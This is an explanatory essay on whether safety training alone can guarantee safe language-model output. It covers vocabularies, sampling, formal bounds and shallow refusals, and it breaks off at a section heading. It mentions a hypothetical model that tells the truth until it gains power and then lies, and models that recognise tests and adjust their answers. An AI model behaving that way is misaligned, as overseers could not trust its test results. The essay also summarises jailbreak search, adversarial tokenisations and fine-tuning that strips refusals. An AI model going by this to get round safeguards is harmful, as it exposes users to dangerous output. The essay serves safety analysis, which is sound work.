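# Is safety training alone enough to prevent unsafe language output? Large token vocabularies, refusal training and formal constraints

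## How a language model chooses its words, and what a guarantee would mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which could help a reader build a weapon or run a fraud. Developers therefore give them safety training, which teaches them to decline dangerous requests. This training works most of the time, but people keep finding inputs that get past it.

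One common argument holds that such failures are unavoidable. A model picks its words from a list that now often has more than 100,000 entries, so it could write far more texts than anyone could test. On this view, training can make unsafe text rare but can't rule it out, and a guarantee has to come from rules that a program applies while the model writes. The argument depends on arithmetic and on the word "guarantee", which people use in at least four senses.

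*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) names three points at which someone can seek a guarantee: in the model's design and training, in the filters and constraints around it once it is in use, and in a formal check of the finished model before release. The paper identifies a drawback in each of the first two. Building safety in can make a model much less capable, and filters don't protect a model that anyone can download, because an attacker can remove them.

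### Tokens and vocabularies

A token is a piece of text that the model reads or writes as one unit. It can be a word, part of a word, or a few bytes. The vocabulary is the fixed set of all tokens the model can read or write, and |V| is its size. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts incoming text into tokens and joins the model's output tokens back into text.

Common English words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into pieces. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, ran 24 tokenizers over Wikipedia articles in 15 languages and found that English took between 1.4 and 1.6 tokens per word. A hundred tokens of English is therefore about 60 to 70 words, or a short paragraph.

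Vocabularies have grown a good deal. GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* models have 201,088, according to their documentation, and their tokenizer extends the o200k tokenizer that GPT-4o and o4-mini use. The model card of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* (2026) lists 262,000. The 4B version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, also from 2026, has 248,320 entries, including some padding.

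Much of the benefit of a larger vocabulary goes to languages other than English. Chiu found that GPT-2's tokenizer needs 8.8 times as many tokens per character for Japanese as for English. It has few Japanese tokens, so it falls back on single bytes. For Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the ratio is 3.7.

### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model takes the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

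$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Since $e$ raised to any finite power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability, even one that would make no sense at that point in the sentence. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

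The probability of a whole text $y_1 \dots y_n$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$P(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose its entire vocabulary is "sorry", "sure", "recipe" and the end marker, and a user has asked it for a poison recipe. For the first token it computes these logits:

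| First token | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 5 | 148.41 | 97.3% |
| sure | 1 | 2.72 | 1.8% |
| recipe | 0 | 1.00 | 0.7% |
| end marker | −1 | 0.37 | 0.2% |

The model nearly always starts with "sorry", and starts with "sure" only 1.8% of the time. Suppose that after "sure" it gives "recipe" a probability of 83%, and after "sure recipe" it gives the end marker 87%. The text "sure recipe" then has probability 0.018 × 0.83 × 0.87, or about 0.013, so the model produces it roughly once in 80 tries. It is rare almost entirely because the model seldom starts with "sure".

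The support of a generating procedure is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. When a program samples directly from the softmax, the support contains every sequence of tokens up to the length limit. There are more of these sequences than texts because, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, different token sequences can produce the same text. A tokenizer may have a single token for "recipe", but the model can also assemble the word from smaller tokens, and the softmax gives that sequence some probability too.

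### Picking a token

Developers seldom have to accept the softmax probabilities as they come. Four settings matter here.

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so nothing is left to chance.
- Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax; values below 1 favour the likely tokens and values above 1 flatten the differences.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales.
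- Top-p sampling does the same with the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

In the toy model, greedy decoding always begins with "sorry". A temperature of 2 raises the probability of "sure" from 1.8% to about 11%, and a temperature of 0.5 cuts it to 0.03%. Top-k with k = 2 removes "recipe" and the end marker as first tokens. Top-p at 0.95 leaves only "sorry", because its probability of 97.3% already exceeds the threshold.

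For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings for Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Top-k and top-p sampling give some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so a deployed model that uses them cannot write every possible text in response to every prompt. These zeros are a poor basis for a guarantee, because which tokens are cut at each step depends on the model's own probabilities, and those depend on the prompt. If rewording a request lowers the probability of "sorry" from above 95% to 94%, top-p at 0.95 allows a second token again.

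### How many texts there are

With |V| tokens to choose from at each of L steps, there are |V|^L possible sequences. For a vocabulary of 200,000 and a length of 100 tokens that is

$$200{,}000^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{530}$$

The observable universe holds around 10^80 atoms. GPT-2's smaller vocabulary still allows about 10^470 different 100-token sequences, and a top-k of 64 leaves up to 4 × 10^180 for any one prompt. A hundred tokens is a very short answer by current standards. TecAdmin lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At that length, with 200,000 tokens to choose from, the number of possible sequences would have more than 670,000 digits.

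No one can check all of these sequences. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) both start from this obstacle. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all the harmful texts a model might write after a given prompt, but in practice there are far too many to list. Whether the number of sequences is also evidence against safety training is a separate question, since nearly all of them are gibberish.

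### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Safety training is any training after pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from raw text) that teaches the model to refuse or avoid unsafe output. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. All three methods change the model's internal numbers, and therefore its logits, but do not remove any token from the vocabulary.

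A refusal is an answer that declines the request, like "sorry" in the toy model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. In the table above, it would be a prompt that changes the logits so that "sorry" no longer has the highest one.

Because an attacker can try many prompts, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between two probabilities. The first is the probability of harmful text after a fixed prompt. The second is the highest such probability that an attacker can find within a set number of attempts, which can be high even when the first is low.

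### Four standards of guarantee

Calling a model's output "guaranteed safe" may mean any of the following, and whether safety training is enough depends on the meaning.

1. A hard guarantee for every prompt: a proof that a given set of outputs has probability zero, whatever the user types.
2. A probabilistic bound for every prompt: a proof that the probability of a given output or set of outputs stays below a stated number, whatever the user types.
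3. A bound for one given prompt: the same kind of proof, but valid only for the prompt in question.
4. A low failure rate in tests: a count of how often the model failed on the prompts that testers tried, with no proof about the rest.

A hard guarantee is the strongest of these. It implies a bound of zero for every prompt, and a bound for every prompt implies a bound for any single prompt. The reverse implications don't hold, and a good test result doesn't prove any of the three.

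Safety training alone cannot deliver a hard guarantee when a program samples straight from the softmax, because the logits stay finite and so every token has a probability above zero. This is true for a vocabulary of any size, including the toy model's four tokens. To give chosen tokens zero probability for every prompt, something outside the training has to set their logits to minus infinity. A rule that does this is called a mask.

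However, a mask can only block what someone has specified. Forbidding the token "recipe" is easy, but nobody has a list of all harmful texts. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states away from regions linked to harm, says that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. Such a guarantee would require a perfect classifier (a separate trained model that labels text as harmful or harmless) for all possible prompts and outputs. The data for training a classifier are finite, and an internal state that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text later. Hard guarantees are therefore realistic for outputs that someone can specify exactly, but not for harm in general.

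A probabilistic bound for every prompt gives up the zero and keeps the protection against jailbreaks, including those that nobody has invented yet. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, define one for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. If $F$ is the set of forbidden responses and $L(y \mid x)$ the probability that the system answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, their certificate requires

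$$L(y \mid x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \text{ in } F$$

Emde and colleagues consider a system that handles 10 requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one forbidden response a year. A year brings about 3 × 10^8 requests, so they set ε at roughly 10^−9. This understates the risk, because the bound applies to each forbidden text separately. With 1,000 forbidden texts, the certificate alone would still allow about 300 forbidden responses a year, and realistic sets are vastly larger. They recognise that adding up the bounds over all forbidden texts is intractable, since the number of texts grows exponentially with length, so in practice they check the certificate against a finite sample. Safety training alone provides no such bound. It lowers the probability of forbidden responses to the prompts that developers thought to include, but gives no guarantee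 for other prompts.

Proofs are feasible even for an ordinary safety-trained model if they cover only a single prompt. The method of Wadhwa and colleagues takes a prompt and a fixed checker, a program that passes or fails each finished response, and computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the model's response passes. If the lower limit is high enough, training was sufficient for that prompt. The calculation must be redone if even one word of the prompt changes. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result is also only as good as the checker, since harmfulness has no complete formal definition. Nazeri and colleagues likewise work with one fixed prompt, and observe that the probability of harmful output after training is often extremely small but "rarely exactly zero".

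Developers mostly report test results. Google DeepMind, for example, tested Gemma 4 without safety filters so that the results would reflect the model itself. It reports "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes but gives no rate. Judged by such tests, safety training can be enough, depending on who ran them, how hard they tried to elicit unsafe output, and what failure rate one accepts.

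High test scores do not reliably predict which system will be easiest to prove things about. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares classifiers that screen text for harm. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B was best at separating harmful from harmless text in tests, scoring 0.9937 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet at each classifier's optimal threshold, the formal certificate covered 80% of the modelled harmful cases for the Llama classifier and 90% for one built on the much older GPT-2. Tests do have one advantage over proofs, which is that people can judge the answers by what they ordinarily mean by harm, without first defining it formally.

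## Does the number of possible token sequences defeat safety training?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay for Scientific American, the University of Tampa philosopher Arvan (2025) argues that neither testing a language model nor looking inside it can ever show that training has made it safe. A chessboard has only 64 squares, yet he counts 10^40 legal moves and between 10^111 and 10^123 possible moves in all. He reasons that a language model is far more complex and its users can type anything they can think of, so every safety test covers a tiny part of what could happen.

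To explain why the untested part matters, he compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers could observe before that date fits both rules. That date has passed, which rules out the second rule, but the same rule with a later date fits all the evidence so far.

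Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a request it ought to refuse. They treat the answer as a guessing game in which each token the model writes is right or wrong compared with the safest possible response. The smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee in such a game is called Littlestone's dimension. Computer scientists have proved, under a standard assumption, that no fast algorithm can approximate it in general. The calculation starts from a table with a row for every token and a column for every safe response, so a larger vocabulary makes the table bigger. Spelda and Stritecky infer that nobody can know a response will be safe before the model has written it and someone has inspected it. They also see a benefit, because attackers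 who want a particular unsafe response face the same unpredictability.

### Why size alone proves little

Learned systems routinely work despite having seen only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Chess is a problem for Arvan's argument, since chess programs beat the best human players after examining almost none of the possible positions. A child who has practised a few hundred sums can add two 20-digit numbers, although there are about 10^40 such sums.

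Testers don't need to try every possible prompt either. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a share $p$ of the prompts that people send. The chance of seeing no unsafe answers in a random sample of $n$ of these prompts is $(1-p)^n$. If testers see none in a sample of 100,000, they can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 3 in 100,000. This result doesn't depend on the number of possible prompts, just as a pollster needs about the same sample size in a large country as in a small one.

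The calculation assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers break that assumption by searching for prompts on which the model fails. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a version of the argument that includes attackers. He says there are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model, and people can discover them only by trying. A larger space does give attackers more places to look, but they succeed only if some prompts make the model fail, and counting sequences can't establish that any do. Researchers have tried to prove that such prompts exist with theorems that rely on further assumptions.

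Arvan's time-limited rule raises a different problem, similar to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", in which every emerald seen so far fits "green until some future date, then blue" as well as it fits "green". If that problem defeats safety training, it defeats every other inference from experience too. Arvan himself proposes managing AI as societies manage people, with police, armies and social incentives, but the evidence that those work is also finite. His stronger point is that models can recognise tests and adjust their answers. A model that did so could look safe without being safe, but that would be true whether its vocabulary had ten tokens or 200,000.

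Littlestone's dimension, which Spelda and Stritecky discuss, can be hard to compute and still be small. With N safe responses to choose from, it is never more than log₂ N, so for a million responses it is below 20. It also describes the best possible learner. An actual model could make many more mistakes, and computing the dimension exactly would not show how many.

### Vocabulary and length

People who make the size argument often cite the vocabulary, but length contributes far more. Choosing one token out of |V| takes log₂|V| bits, or yes/no decisions. That is about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 17.6 bits for a vocabulary of 200,000. In bits, the earlier count of possible sequences becomes

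$$|V|^L = 2^{L \log_2 |V|}$$

When the number of possible token sequences is written as a power of two, quadrupling GPT-2's vocabulary adds two bits per token, which raises the exponent by 13%. Doubling the length of the text doubles the exponent.

A larger vocabulary also makes texts shorter, because more words have a token of their own. Since 15.6 divided by 17.6 is about 0.89, the two effects cancel out when the larger vocabulary saves about 11% of the tokens. If it saves more, there are fewer possible sequences of the text's length than before. When a text shrinks from 100 tokens to 85, for example, the number falls by a factor of about 3 × 10^19.

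For English, the reduction in tokens is near the break-even point. Chiu's range of 1.4 to 1.6 tokens per word means that even switching from the tokenizer that uses the most tokens to the one that uses the fewest cuts the count by only an eighth. For Japanese, the reduction is well past that point. Relative to English, Gemma 2's tokenizer needs 58% fewer tokens for Japanese than GPT-2's does. A model that wrote single bytes would need a vocabulary of only 256, but a 400-byte paragraph would be one of 2^3200 possible sequences. A paragraph of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 is one of about 2^1760. If more possible sequences made a model more dangerous, the byte-level model would be the more dangerous one, despite its much smaller vocabulary.

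Models also concentrate their probability on very few of these sequences. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens. A model that always chose evenly among five tokens would have a branching factor of 5. In answers sampled from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A model that stayed at 1.2 for 100 tokens would have about 80 million effective sequences instead of 10^530.

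This describes typical output, though. Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, and a rare unsafe answer may well begin with a token that this setting excludes.

### One text, many token sequences

The vocabulary does create one gap in training, because many token sequences can produce the same text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "revolution" as an example. Suppose the vocabulary contains each individual letter as well as "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. The tokenizer always picks the whole word, which is the standard tokenisation, but there are eight others, such as "re" + "v" + "ol" + "ution" or ten separate letters. A text of twenty such words has 9^20 tokenisations, or about 10^19, and ordinary training shows the model only one of them.

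Steger and colleagues tested how a model handles non-standard tokenisations of the same text. They trained a small Llama model, with about a billion parameters, on questions about the letters in words. With standard tokenisation, it answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when they tokenised the questions at random, and fell to 6.1% when they searched for the tokenisation of each question that most harmed the model's performance.

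They then trained the model on randomly tokenised questions. One version used 10,000 questions with ten random tokenisations each, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. At a moderate level of randomness, this cut the loss in accuracy on random test tokenisations from 29.8 points to 0.5. The model did best against the deliberate search when trained with a method that samples tokenisations more evenly, still answering 69.6% of questions correctly. Accuracy on standard tokenisations hardly changed.

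A small sample therefore protected the model almost completely against random variation, but only partly against a search. Models trained on a more even sample did better against the search than models trained with the first version of the training. That version splits tokens in two, then splits the pieces again, so it can't produce "re", "vol", "ution" unless "revol" or "volution" is also a token. The 69.6% may be too favourable, since the search tried only some of the possible tokenisations and a better search might find worse cases. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how random tokenisation in training would affect refusals.

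Other models have handled tokenisations they never saw in training much better. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), instruction-trained models kept up to 93.4% of their performance on 20 benchmarks with randomly tokenised text and 90.8% with text split into single characters. This ability came from the instruction training. Models without it recovered the meaning of the text but treated the odd tokenisation as misspelling, reproduced the apparent errors and drifted into nonsense. Training on standard tokenisations therefore generalised to others, and the coverage argument leaves out this kind of generalisation.

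Language models are not dependably robust to unusual tokenisations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) covers 27 languages and six tasks, and robustness varied widely among languages, tasks and models. Unusual tokenisations can also weaken a model's refusals, although researchers have demonstrated this only for English.

Developers can close this gap without training. If a service accepts only text, its own tokenizer produces the standard tokenisation. If it accepts tokens, a program can convert them back to text and tokenise it again, which reduces all 10^19 versions to one. Developers can guarantee that the input uses the standard tokenisation because that tokenisation has an exact definition. This doesn't protect against misspellings, paraphrases or other changes to the text itself. Like any filter outside the model, it also doesn't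 protect downloaded models.

### Tokens that training hardly touches

Some vocabulary entries hardly ever occur in the training data. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) explains that these tokens get too few updates during training for the model to properly learn what they mean. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token that caused erratic behaviour in GPT models. The coverage argument is stronger for such tokens, because the model has little or nothing to generalise from.

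*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) estimates that about 6,000 of the 151,936 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B's vocabulary, or 3.87%, are effectively unused. Many of them are Thai or Arabic. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examines three models for writing code. In the two with larger vocabularies, most of the under-trained tokens are also words or characters in non-Latin scripts. In the third, 44% of them come from variable names in programs.

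*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) covers 23 models. Many of their vocabularies contain Chinese tokens from polluted web text, mostly about pornography and online gambling. The vocabularies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no such tokens.

A large vocabulary leaves room for under-trained tokens, but their number also depends on how developers build the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers with vocabularies of similar size. The one that used its last 10% of entries for sequences of several words had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding pieces of words. None of this work measured whether under-trained tokens make a model less likely to refuse, so the link to unsafe output is plausible but unproven. Developers can also fix the problem fairly simply by using the method behind the Qwen estimate to find suspect tokens without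 running the model, then removing or blocking them.

### Narrow output layers

A more technical worry is that the model's last layer, which produces the logits, can't set them independently of each other. It computes every logit from the same D numbers, which summarize the text so far, and D is usually much smaller than |V|. In one of the models described below, D is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. As *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains, the model therefore cannot represent some probability distributions over the vocabulary. This limit is usually called the softmax bottleneck.

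The number of possible token sequences doesn't stop a model from learning to refuse. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that a model with D of just 2 can match the correct next token's probability to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. If each token is a point on a circle, an arrow from the centre towards one point gives that token the highest logit, and a longer arrow brings its probability closer to 1. A narrow layer can therefore make "sorry" almost certain, even with 200,000 alternatives.

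Godey and Artzi are more concerned about how models learn. During training, an algorithm calculates how every logit should change and sends that correction back through the last layer to the rest of the network. In GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and two other model families, they found that 95 to 99% of the correction's size is lost in that layer. They also trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the width of the path through the last layer. The widest needed 700 million tokens of text to reach the level that the narrowest reached after 11 billion. In another test, a model only had to learn to repeat one symbol. This became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072, and at the largest size the output was gibberish.

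If that is right, a large vocabulary could make all training less efficient, including safety training. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts that part of the correction can't pass through the last layer but disputes that this does harm, because that part still changes the last layer itself. In the repetition test, every example was one symbol repeated 64 times, so with the largest vocabulary the model saw only about five independent examples per symbol. That alone could explain the failure. Murugan also enlarged a tiny model's vocabulary from 256 to 4,096 by adding tokens that were never the right answer, and its error rose only from 2.259 to 2.264.

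The objection to the repetition test is convincing. The other results don't settle the wider dispute, because they come from models with at most a few million parameters and because tokens that are never correct are easier to learn about than real ones. Neither side tested refusals. At worst, Godey and Artzi's finding means that safety training needs more data when the vocabulary is larger.

### Can a learner work out what is safe from examples?

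The most general impossibility result in this area doesn't involve vocabulary size. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) analyse a game between a learner and an adversary, where a "language" is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks a target language K and a harmful language H from two lists of candidates. In each round it reveals a string and labels it as belonging to K or to H. Some strings may belong to both. The adversary chooses the order, but it must eventually reveal every string in either language.

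After each round, the learner must produce a new string that is in K but not in H. It gets no feedback on whether it succeeded. It wins if, from some round onwards, it makes no more mistakes. If K contains no safe strings, or only finitely many, the learner must eventually respond with a special symbol that means "nothing safe to say".

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that the learner can always win without H. This was a surprise because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that a seemingly similar task is impossible. In Gold's version, the learner must identify exactly which candidate language the examples come from. This is difficult because examples from a small language also fit any larger language that contains it.

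Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that harmful examples, which show the learner what to leave out, don't help it enough to identify the safe set. Their proof uses integers as strings. Let K be all the integers, and let H at first be the even numbers from zero upwards. The safe set is then the odd positive numbers and all the negative ones. As soon as the learner names that set, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful too. Each time the learner corrects its answer, the adversary reveals another harmful number, first −2, then −3, and so on. If at some stage the learner never names the current safe set, the adversary leaves H as it is and the learner stays wrong. If the learner always catches up, every negative number is eventually revealed to be harmful, and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

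A chatbot only has to produce safe strings, not identify the whole safe set, but this is no easier in general. Suppose a learner could always do this, or report when no safe string exists. Given two candidate languages A and B, run the learner with A as the target and B as the harmful language. If it eventually reports that there is nothing safe to say, A must lie inside B (leaving aside the case where only finitely many safe strings remain). By repeating this for every pair, one could sort the candidates and always choose the smallest that fits the examples. That would identify the target language, which Gold proved impossible, so no such learner can exist.

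Real training is much easier for the learner than this game, because nobody rearranges the training data after every guess to mislead the model. A learner that made one mistake in every billion rounds forever would lose the game, although that failure rate would meet many practical standards. The proofs also require infinite languages, but a real model has a length limit, so its number of possible outputs is finite, though enormous. Vocabulary size makes no difference to the proofs, since two tokens are enough to write every whole number.

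A learner that never outputs anything never produces anything harmful. It loses the game only because it outputs nothing even when a safe output is available. The theorem is therefore about how hard it is to be both safe and useful, and a developer who accepts some unnecessary refusals has an easier task.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues identify an easier case, in which every possible pair of target language K and harmful language H leaves infinitely many safe strings. A cautious learner then succeeds by assuming the smallest K and the largest H that fit the examples, and picking from what is left. Ordinary chatbots are probably closer to this case, because they nearly always have something harmless to say. The problem becomes intractable mainly when the definition of harm is so broad that it may cover everything in K. A narrow definition, such as all strings that contain the word "bomb",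 would be easy to follow.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the learner works, so replacing safety training with a classifier that learns from examples which outputs to block doesn't avoid the problem. A rule written out in full avoids it, because nobody has to infer H from examples. But Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that even with such a rule, no algorithm can decide for every K and H whether any safe output remains.

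## What safety training does to the probability of unsafe text

Developers often do safety training with reinforcement learning, a method whose ideal result has an exact formula. They start from a reference model, usually one that already follows instructions, and a reward r(x, y), a number that rates text y as an answer to prompt x. Training changes the model so that its answers earn a higher average reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for differing from the reference model, because otherwise the model can learn to repeat odd texts that happen to score well.

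### The ideal result of training

For a given prompt, training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of log(p/p_ref) over texts drawn from p, and it is zero only when p and p_ref are identical. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

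To find the maximum, put both terms under a single average:

$$-\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}\right]$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum over all texts, Z(x), turns them into probabilities. Call these p*. The expression then equals λ log Z(x) − λ KL(p‖p*). The first part doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest when p and p* are identical. The optimum is therefore

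$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Training changes the probabilities of texts, but any text the reference model could produce is still possible afterward, because e raised to a finite power is above zero.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain harmful text 1 time in 100, and the reward for that text is 10λ lower than for every other text. Training multiplies the text's probability by e^−10, or about 0.000045, which lowers it to about 4.5 in 10 million (dividing by Z(x) barely changes this). A service that received the prompt 100 million times would produce the text about 45 times. Halving λ while keeping the rewards the same doubles the exponent and lowers the probability to about 2 in 100 billion. With the original λ, a reward gap of 16λ would lower the probability of this text on this prompt to about 10^−9, but Emde and colleagues wanted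 that level for every forbidden text and every prompt. If the reference model wrote the text half the time on another prompt, a gap of 10λ would lower the probability there to about 1 in 22,000.

The formula describes the best that training could do with a given reward. Actual training takes a limited number of steps on a limited set of prompts, and the reward usually comes from another model, which can score an answer wrongly. If that model scores a harmful text as highly as a harmless one, the reward does nothing to make the harmful text less likely. Dropping the drift penalty doesn't produce a hard guarantee either. The ideal model would then write only the texts with the highest reward, but a softmax with finite logits can only approach that. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum as the formula but doesn't compute the reward separately.

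### Sampling settings

Top-k and top-p sampling can turn some of these small probabilities into exact zeros, but they act on one token at a time, so the result depends on which of the text's tokens are unlikely. A harmful text might have a probability of 4.5 in 10 million entirely because its first token is that unlikely. If a refusal takes nearly all the remaining probability, top-p at 0.95 removes that first token and therefore the whole text. Top-k with k = 64 may let it through, because it always keeps 64 tokens, however unlikely they are.

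A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 86%, also has a probability of 4.5 in 10 million. Neither setting removes any of its tokens, and greedy decoding would produce it every time. The probability of a single text is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

Greedy decoding leaves one possible text per prompt. If that text is harmless, the probability of harm for that prompt is zero, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. But the zero depends on the prompt, as it does with top-k and top-p. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3-4B at temperature 0, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, and an automated attacker still found a working prompt for 95% of 83 harmful requests.

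### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

In many safety-trained models, most of the protection comes from the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, which have had no safety training. For 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, they measured how far the chat and base models' probabilities diverged at each token of the answer. The probabilities diverged much more over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained model predicted much the same next words as its base model.

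The toy model described earlier has this weakness: it seldom starts with "sure", but once it has, it usually continues with "recipe".

Starting an answer with a refusal can prevent most harmful output, even in a model without safety training. Llama 2 Chat began its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. People who start a sentence by refusing seldom go on to comply, and base models learn that pattern from ordinary text. A model can therefore do well in safety tests even if training changed little more than how its answers begin.

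Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples used in training. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely starts a harmful reply, so it has little chance to learn to stop partway through one.

The formula for the ideal result covers whole texts, so it also determines what the model should do after a harmful opening, and nothing in it makes refusals shallow. As an invented example, suppose the reference model would turn back from a harmful opening once in 1,000 times, and the reward for carrying on is 10λ lower than for turning back. The ideal trained model would then carry on only about 4% of the time, so training could in principle protect the rest of the answer too. In practice, Llama 2 Chat carried on to a harmful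 answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already in place, and 57.0% after 40 tokens.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by supplying the missing examples. They trained Llama 2 Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the example response was an immediate refusal, and otherwise it began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

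| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts optimised by an algorithm | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. On ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety gains were largest on the tests that most resembled the new training examples. Optimised prompts still worked on almost one request in five.

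Shallow refusals are also easy to undo for anyone who can train the model further. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues then limited how far such training could shift the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens. After a full training run on the same examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this limit and 88.9% without it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could impose the limit, but people who download a model can leave it out.

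More recent training methods suppress unsafe tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard direct preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. In all three models tested, the staged version's total suppression of unsafe tokens across 200 unsafe answers was about three times as strong. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression score was 9.0 with the staged version, compared with 3.3 with the standard one.

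Models also seem to have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a program inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the answer's own tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) points to a similarly narrow change inside the network. It traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in their internal activations.

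### Models that do not write from left to right

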